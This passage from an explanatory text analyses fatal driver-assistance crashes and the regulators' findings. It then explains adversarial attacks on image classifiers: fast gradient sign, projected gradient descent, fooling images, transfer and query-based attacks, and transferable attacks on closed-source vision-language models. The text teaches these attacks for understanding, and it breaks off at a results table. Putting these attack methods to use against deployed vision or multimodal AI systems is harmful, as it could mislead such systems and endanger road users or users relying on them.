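By the end of July Tesla seemed less certain. On 28 July its staff privately briefed aides to the US Senate's commerce committee. According to Reuters' *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016), they said they were still trying to understand the "system failure" and were considering two theories. In the first, both the camera and the radar failed to detect the trailer. In the second, the radar detected it but the software discarded the signal, as it would for a bridge. Associated Press' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) gave nearly the same account, but added that the camera also missed the truck in the second theory. Both agencies relied on an unnamed person familiar with the meeting. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016) reported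 that Tesla declined to discuss the meeting, except to say it had not suggested that the cameras or radar "caused" the accident.

The two theories differ on whether the radar detected the trailer. Tesla's public reply to Mobileye treated the sign-like signal as the cause, but four weeks later it was one of two possible causes.

### Two sensors that had to agree

All these explanations depend on a rule in the braking software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the regulator's defect investigation, states that the system braked automatically only when the camera and the radar agreed. According to the NTSB, Tesla's added function could, with cruise control on, brake for an object that the camera detected in the car's path but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too.

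Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle at one road sign in 1,000 and misses one real obstacle in ten. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both sensors to agree cuts false braking to one sign in a million. But the car then reacts to only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real obstacles, so it misses 19% instead of 10%. It could miss an even larger share of objects that are difficult for both sensors, such as a high trailer seen from the side.

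Under the rule, a single failure would have been enough to keep the brakes off, whether the camera missed the trailer, the radar missed it, or the software discarded the radar's signal. The agencies' published findings do not include what the camera and the radar each registered, so readers cannot tell from them which of these happened.

There is reason to expect that the camera would have had trouble with the trailer in any light. Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip identified vehicles using a large collection of images of vehicles from behind. NHTSA notes that the side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target in that collection, and that the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The mismatch resembles the failures on unusual viewpoints that Alcorn and colleagues found, but here it followed from a choice to build a system for preventing rear-end collisions,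 which mostly needs to recognise the backs of vehicles.

Mobileye's explanation accounts only for the failure to recognise the trailer as a vehicle, but Tesla's added function was supposed to work without that recognition. In principle, the car could have braked for a large object in its lane without knowing that it was a truck. Tesla's account of the white side and the overhead sign would explain why this function failed as well, but neither agency established whether that account was right.

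### The light, and the missing pictures

The sun probably did not blind the Tesla's camera. The weather was clear, and the sun was high in the sky behind the car. A witness driving west behind the truck, towards the sun, told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. NHTSA's team concluded that the sun would have lit up the objects in front of the Tesla. The camera system could report a fault when the sun blinded it, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), but neither agency mentions such a fault.

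Poor contrast is harder to rule out. Sunlight from behind the car would have made the white trailer bright, perhaps nearly as bright as the sky. The one-megapixel camera recorded only shades of grey, so unlike the witness, it could not have distinguished the trailer from a clear blue sky by colour.

The road sloped down to the junction at about 2.15%, according to the NTSB, so a car 500 feet away would have been some 11 feet higher than the truck. Its camera would have been roughly level with the top of the trailer, and most of the white side would have had ground or trees behind it. By this rough calculation, much of the side would have had sky behind it only in the last two seconds or so. That was also when the trailer was in the car's path, so the slope makes Tesla's explanation less likely for the approach as a whole but does not rule it out at the end.

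A picture from the camera might have settled the question, but investigators had none. They recovered eight images from the car's memory card, all from an earlier, unrelated event. Electronic Design explains how the car saved images: when a collision warning or automatic braking occurred, the system kept eight frames taken one second apart around that moment. In the crash there was no warning and no automatic braking, so nothing prompted the system to save any frames. (After a similar crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla was able to supply forward-facing video, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records.)

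Investigators also depended on Tesla for the data they did have. The car could record hundreds of measurements in a format that only Tesla's software could read. Tesla converted 53 of them, along with 42 types of error message, after the NTSB had decided which were relevant. The agency complained that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

### The same failure in another car

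Soon after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. The first tests imitated rear-end collisions, with a vehicle ahead that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. Testers ran them under manual control, with cruise control on, and with both cruise control and automatic steering on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these tests. The testers then moved a realistic artificial vehicle across the cars' path, either straight or in a left turn, and neither car responded effectively.

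The agency also asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers about their products. None said that its AEB systems, up to the 2016 model year, were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. This weakness was already known from an NHTSA-sponsored research project, which reported in 2011 that test systems usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all. The researchers noted that the target was in view only briefly, and that making a car brake more readily for crossing traffic could also make it brake when there was no danger.

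These results are the strongest evidence against treating the colour of the trailer as the main explanation. A different make of car failed in the same kind of situation, with no white trailer and no need for an unusual sky. Brightness may still have played a part in Florida, but the results show that the Tesla could have failed without it. This agrees with the NTSB's finding that the Tesla's control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

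The evidence goes no further than that finding. Tesla inferred that the trailer blended into the sky and that its radar signal resembled that of a sign. Both inferences are plausible, and Tesla knew its own software better than anyone else, but it never published measurements from the crash to support them. Confirming the popular version would require the camera's picture and the image software's output for it. Even then, "the classifier saw sky" would probably be the wrong description, because the software was designed to detect vehicles and obstacles and could miss the trailer by returning nothing, without labeling it "sky".

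### The drivers and the design

Nobody had altered the trailer to deceive the car or corrupted the data used to develop its software, so the crash was an accidental failure, regardless of how the trailer looked to the camera.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause covers the two drivers' actions and Autopilot's design, but not the failure to detect the truck. The truck driver failed to give way to the car. The car driver relied too much on the automation, so he was inattentive and did not react to the truck. Autopilot's design contributed to that reliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

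Police cited the truck driver for failing to yield. He first told NHTSA's investigators that he had not seen the Tesla. In a second interview, he said he had stopped, begun to turn, and then seen the car come over the crest, but thought he had time to finish the turn. A blood test showed he had used cannabis, but the NTSB could not tell whether it was affecting him at the time.

The Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered before the collision. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and six of them were followed by a chime. After each chime he touched the wheel for one to three seconds, and Autopilot continued. No warning appeared in the last six minutes before the crash.

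Early news reports claimed that the driver was watching a film. NHTSA's team found a laptop, and a mount for it fixed to the front passenger seat, but no DVD player, discs or other sign of films. The laptop was too badly damaged to show whether it had been in use. The driver's injuries indicated that his head was turned to the right, which is consistent with distraction but does not identify the cause. The NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to the road but could not determine why.

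The agency was more definite about the design. The car monitored the driver's attention by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel, but a person can touch a wheel without looking at the road. At speeds above 45 mph, the first warning could take between one and five minutes to appear. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses, but the software did not enforce this. The highway near Williston had junctions and private driveways, so the driver could use the system there even though it was unable to recognise crossing traffic.

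NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017, eight months before the NTSB's report, without identifying a defect. It found that the systems had worked as designed and were as capable as those in other cars of the time. But it also stated that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

In September 2016, Tesla changed Autopilot to warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel and to lock them out temporarily after three warnings. But drivers could still activate it on any road with adequate lane markings, so the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

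## Have later driving systems failed in the same way?

In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer that was crossing a Florida highway, much as the car near Williston had. Other driving systems have failed differently. A system has to sense an object, label it, track its movement and brake in time, and a fault at any of these steps can cause a crash. The failures described here were all accidental, unlike the errors researchers have caused by altering road signs.

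### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, drove itself along mapped routes while an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. According to the NTSB's report, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 350 feet away. That was early enough to avoid her, so the decisive failures came after the sensors had picked her up.

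The software labelled each object, then predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. An object newly labelled "other", meaning unknown, had neither earlier positions nor a goal to use, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The NTSB's timeline shows how the label changes affected the woman's predicted path.

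| Time before the collision | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 seconds | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 seconds | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Staying still |
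| 2.5 seconds | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 seconds | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road. She entered the lane next to the car's about 3.9 seconds before the collision, and 2.4 seconds later she had crossed its 13.6 feet and was partly in the car's own lane, a speed of about 5.7 feet a second. A program that kept a record of her positions could have estimated that speed and predicted that she would walk in front of the car. Uber's program kept losing the positions, and when its label for her stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane as a car or a cyclist would.

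A stable, correct label would probably have helped. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from someone's speed if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. It never gave the woman that label. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of two classes, which may have made the label less stable. The company already knew that people crossed in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians.

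The decision to brake also failed. When the software finally placed the woman in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before the collision, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. In such an emergency, the system waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms and expected the operator to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would only make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the collision and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

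The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

The Volvo had its own AEB, which could recognise pedestrians, but it was inactive while Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its AEB avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those results assume the sensors worked perfectly. Track tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, gave them some support, as a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

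After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation does not show how much each change mattered.

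### Another trailer, before sunrise

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 was much more like the one at Williston. A truck pulled out of a farm's driveway and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of its trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The front of the truck had entered the Tesla's lane about three seconds before the impact, by a rough calculation from the truck's speed and the point of impact.

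The crash happened at 6:17 in the morning, 27 minutes before sunrise, so a white trailer against a bright sky cannot explain it. A very similar failure in near-darkness is another reason to doubt that brightness was the main problem at Williston.

This time Tesla gave a more specific explanation, telling the NTSB that the camera software did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that its detections never matched the radar data. AEB still required the two sensors to agree, so the camera software's failure was enough to prevent automatic emergency braking, whatever the radar registered. The NTSB did not report whether the radar had picked up the trailer. Tesla also said that it had not designed its collision warning or AEB to handle crossing traffic or prevent crashes at high speed.

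So nearly three years after Williston, the design gap remained, and drivers could still use Autopilot outside its intended conditions. The five-mile stretch of highway around the crash site had 34 side roads and private driveways. After Williston, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers restrict where such systems can be used, and only Tesla did not officially respond. During the investigation of another crash, Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system.

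That argument depends on the driver paying attention. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the collision, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, with Tesla's design as a contributing factor. It also criticised NHTSA for having no way to check that carmakers restrict these systems to suitable conditions.

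### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can drive on city streets as well as highways, but the driver must supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor.

NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) into FSD's performance in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which is required before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA was also reviewing six more incidents that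 might be related.

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. NHTSA then learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

These failures began with sensing, because glare, fog or dust had obscured the cameras' view. "Never detected" refers to a failure of detection and "lost track" to a failure of tracking, but NHTSA does not say how many crashes were of each kind. The missed object, a vehicle ahead in the lane, was also much more ordinary than a trailer seen from the side, and even the 2016 systems were designed to react to it.

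The warning matters because the driver is supposed to take over when the system cannot cope, and may not realise how little the cameras can detect. Hekler and colleagues showed that a network's confidence, even after correction, can be a poor guide on badly degraded images, so the software cannot rely on confidence alone to decide when to warn.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented them, and its analysis suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

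NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. One concerned a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another sought the messages, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

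The document is not public. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the site's editor argued that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the document's title. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for this request to 23 September. In early December 2026, the investigation appeared to be still open, with no recall announced and no public answer about the document.

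### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla argues against radar on the grounds that a second sensor can make the system's picture of the road worse. In a post quoted by Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than information. He also pointed out that people drive with their eyes. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose between their readings, and errors from a poor sensor can cause it to reject correct readings from a good one.

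The dispute depends partly on how the software combines the sensors. In the earlier invented example, the camera and the radar each missed one obstacle in ten. Suppose that in fog the camera misses nine in ten, while the radar still misses one in ten. If the sensors' errors are still unrelated, the results are as follows.

| What makes the car brake | Obstacles missed in clear weather | Obstacles missed in fog | False braking at signs |
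| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 10% | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Camera and radar both report an obstacle | 19% | 91% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 9% | About 2 in 1,000 |

If both sensors must agree before the car brakes, as at Williston and Delray Beach, adding the radar makes the car miss more obstacles. If either sensor is enough, the car misses far fewer obstacles but brakes for about twice as many signs as with the camera alone. False braking is dangerous too, because the car behind may not stop in time. A better rule would give the radar more weight when the camera's view is poor, but the software would have to detect that the view was poor, and NHTSA believes FSD may be failing to do that.

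Some of the evidence from crashes supports Tesla's position. The car at Delray Beach had a camera and a radar, and Uber's car at Tempe had lidar as well. The radar on Uber's car detected the woman first and estimated her speed. Less than half a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as new, with no history or speed. Having more sensors did not help because the software combined their results badly.

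But the Tempe crash is also evidence for redundancy, which means having a second way to detect an object when the first fails. Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or light, so they do not need streetlights or the sun. They had detected the woman at least 5.2 seconds before the collision, but she became visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about two seconds before it. The recordings make the road look darker than it was to a person there, according to the NTSB, so they do not show when an attentive driver would have seen her. They also do not show what a newer camera system could have detected.

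Redundancy helps most when the sensors have different weaknesses. Several cameras can cover different directions, but fog can affect all of them at once. Radar works at much longer wavelengths, so fog and dust affect it less, although it often gives poor detail.

Musk has conceded part of this point. In private messages that Electrek's editor published, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He maintained that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice, and that cameras alone were safer than cameras with ordinary radar. Electrek disputes the first claim, and reports that Tesla's engineers had warned him that rain or sun could blind the cameras. *Nhtsa tesla full self driving investigation crashes* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2024) notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines lidar, radar and cameras. This shows that other engineers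 have judged the extra sensors worthwhile, but not how much the sensors affect safety.

Tesla has also said that it eliminated the loss of performance from glare without another sensor, by using "direct photon-counting". It announced the feature in April 2025, according to the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the agency's investigation. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished picture, in which bright areas may have lost their detail. That could plausibly help with glare, unless the light has overwhelmed the sensor itself. It would help less in thick fog or dust, where little of the light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA was still asking which cars had the feature and what Tesla's tests had found.

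The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the same system with and without radar, on the same roads and in the same weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons it has between versions, including tests in poor visibility before and after the move to cameras alone. The crashes show that cameras can fail in these conditions and that extra sensors can help, but without public results from such comparisons, we can't tell which complete system would crash less often.

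### Why a crash count is not a failure rate

Crash counts do not give a failure rate without comparable mileage. This applies both to the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles and to a much higher count from a single month. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal.

If one system has nine crashes in ten million miles driven in fog and another has three in one million, the second has fewer crashes but a higher rate, at 3 per million miles compared with 0.9 for the first. The number of vehicles can't replace the mileage, because some owners may use FSD every day and others may have tried it once.

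Even with the total mileage, the average crash rate could be misleading, because a system that does most of its driving in clear weather may have a low rate even if it often fails in fog. Drivers may also switch it off when visibility gets worse, so a fair comparison with human driving needs similar roads and weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control. The agency could then calculate overall rates, but not the rate in fog or glare unless Tesla can also identify the miles driven in those conditions.

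The same caution applies to other companies' systems and to favourable statistics. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency is investigating another driver-assistance system after five crashes into stopped vehicles. Those crashes are enough to justify an inquiry but not to rank openpilot against FSD. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than human drivers "weak and misleading". Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

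## How can an invisible change to an image alter its label?

The errors described so far were accidental, but people can also cause them deliberately, often by changing a picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person but gets a different label from a network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled every one "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They found such a change for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

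### The attacker's problem

During training, the images stay fixed and the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker with a copy of the finished model keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Write *x* for the original image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, *y* for its correct label, *θ* for the model's weights and *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) for the loss. The attacker looks for a list of changes, *δ*, that solves this problem:

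make *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) as large as possible, with every change in *δ* between −*ε* and +*ε*

The limit *ε* (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget. A budget of 0.004, or about 1/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by roughly one step. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, *t*, minimizes *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *t*) within the same limits.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this form of the problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen the wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest overall change that would produce it. A fixed budget makes attacks easier to compare because each can change the image by up to the same amount.

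The budget only approximates the real condition that a person still sees the same object. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture plain grey, which nobody could label. A small budget also excludes many changes that people would hardly notice. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees keeps the object obvious but changes many pixel values by far more than 0.004.

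### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a very fast way to get an approximate solution, which they described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The training program already computes a gradient for every weight. If it carries the same calculation back one stage further, to the input, it gets a gradient for every pixel value as well. Call these gradients *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, up to *g*ₙ for the last value. For small changes, the loss is roughly

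*L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ≈ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*δ*ₙ

The attacker can make each term as large as possible separately. Where the gradient is positive, the best change is +*ε*, and where it is negative, the best change is −*ε*. Suppose an image had only three values, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the budget was 0.004. The best changes would be +0.004, −0.004 and +0.004, and the loss would rise by 0.004 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.0032. For a whole image, the rule is

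*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x*′ is the altered image, ∇ₓ*L* is the list of gradients for all the pixel values, and "sign" replaces each gradient with +1 or −1. This rule is called the fast gradient sign method. To target the label *t*, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for *t* and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower that loss. The rule changes every value by the full budget, even those with little influence on the loss, because the budget limits each value separately and leaving one unchanged would not allow a larger change to another.

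Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph of a panda, changing each value by one step in 255. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the example. The two pictures look identical. The researchers did not have to choose "gibbon", because raising the loss for "panda" was enough to cause the error. Since the network was more confident in the wrong label than in the right one, a check for low confidence would not have revealed the attack.

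The method also worked on whole test sets. With a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on pictures of handwritten digits to 99.9%. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

### Why noise is harmless and a directed change is not

Classifiers work despite the random noise that cameras add to every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why an invisible change can matter when that noise does not. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels on each side, with 150,528 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.004 moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004.

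An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of every change so that all the effects move the score in the same direction. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.00004, or about 6. If the signs are random instead, about half of the effects raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows only with the square root of the number of values. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.00004, or about 0.016.

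The next table applies both changes to the truck, bus and sign scores from the earlier example, assuming that the truck's score is linear in this way and the other two scores stay the same.

| Change to each pixel value | Truck's score | Truck | Bus | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.004, with random signs | About 1.98 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.004, with every sign chosen | About −4.0 | 0.5% | 71% | 29% |

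Every pixel value changes by the same amount in the last two rows, so a person would see almost no difference between the three pictures. Random changes would typically have to be 388 times larger to move the score by 6. That is about 1.55 per value, which is more than the whole range from black to white, 1.

Experiments with real networks show the same contrast. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Directed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Training on noisy pictures gives little protection, because random noise almost never resembles the change an attacker would choose. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network with two kinds of noise, it misclassified 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% when trained without noise.

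A deep network is not linear overall, but the success of the fast gradient sign method strongly suggests that it behaves almost linearly over small changes to its input. Researchers disagree about whether this near-linearity is the main reason for the weakness.

### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss exactly only at the original image. As the image changes, so do the gradients, and a direction that raised the loss at first may stop working. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient before each one:

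*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

In this formula, *x*ᵗ is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the size of one step, which is smaller than the budget. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its limit. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. After four steps upwards it reaches 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can come down to 106. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

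The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested both methods on a network they had trained to resist attacks, using tiny colour photographs and changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network labelled 87.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with the one-step attack alone would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

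Even a strong attack might miss a better solution elsewhere within the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar. The researchers inferred that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, though the experiments do not prove that no better solution exists.

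### Near-certain labels for meaningless pictures

An attacker doesn't have to start from a photograph. The unrecognisable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues produced, often called fooling images, are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person sees no object in them. In most of the experiments, a program randomly altered pictures from a collection and kept an altered picture if the network gave it a higher score for some label than it had given any earlier picture.

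After 20,000 rounds of altering pixels independently, the program had produced pictures that the ImageNet network labelled with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. The median confidence across all classes was about 22%. With a drawing method that tended to produce regular, repeated patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

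Many of these patterned pictures contained a fragment of what the label described. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search needed to produce only features that distinguished one class from the others, not the whole object. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that each copy had added to it.

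The same linear behaviour that makes networks vulnerable to small changes may explain part of this result. A linear score can keep rising as a picture moves further from anything in the training data, and softmax then turns the high score into near-certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took only one step along a ten-class network's gradient for a chosen class. On average, 75% of their attempts produced a picture that the network assigned to that class.

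Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining networks with a separate label for fooling images. The ImageNet network became much harder to fool, and its median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. A network for handwritten digits did not improve, even after 15 rounds of retraining, and the program kept finding new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

### Attacking a model without seeing its weights

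The gradient methods require the model's weights, which most companies keep secret. An attacker without them can make the adversarial example on a different model, since an example that fools one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by dividing 60,000 pictures of digits into two halves and training networks on each. When they made the smallest changes that fooled a network from one half, a network of the same design from the other half got only 5.9% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 2.4% for equally strong random noise. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, while the error rate for equally enlarged noise rose only to 2.7%. A change can therefore fool a network trained on different pictures, but it may have to be larger.

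The linear example helps explain why. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's for only 60% of the pixel values. The attacker's change lowers the truck's score through those values and raises it through the other 40%, for a net drop of 20% of 6, or about 1.2. That is still about 75 times the typical effect of random noise, and it would reduce the truck's score from 2.0 to 0.8, below the bus's 1.0.

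Models trained on similar pictures for the same task probably learn similar weights, so their gradients should partly agree. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier. When both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 85% of the time. Adversarial images transfer less reliably between some other pairs of models. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to only 21% of the fooling images made for GoogLeNet.

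An attacker can also learn about a model by sending it many slightly different images. If a small change lowers the score for the correct label, the attacker keeps it and tries another. Estimating a single gradient by testing the pixel values one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries. More efficient methods change all the values at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two outputs. After many such comparisons, the attacker can get a rough estimate of the gradient by averaging the directions, giving more weight to those that made a bigger difference.

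Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. The approach works even when a model returns only text, if the attacker can score how close the text is to the desired answer. They put visible patterns on billboards and bus shelters in a driving simulator, so they did not test invisible changes or attacks on real roads. Patterns made for one driving model were 73–91% as effective on the others.

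A transfer attack requires no contact with the target model, but the attacker can't be sure in advance that it will work. Querying the target lets the attacker see how it behaves, but the queries may cost money, and the provider may notice thousands of nearly identical pictures.

### Attacks on current vision-language models

A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so attackers usually choose a target picture and try to make the chatbot describe the original picture as if it were the target. They use freely available models, such as CLIP, that turn images into lists of numbers. They alter the original until those models give it numbers close to the target's, and then send the altered picture to the chatbot.

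*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on five commercial models. The test used 1,000 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair altered to resemble the other, its target, in the models' descriptions. Each colour value could change by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Each model described both the altered picture and the target, and another AI model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares the paper's attack with the better of two earlier ones.

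| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
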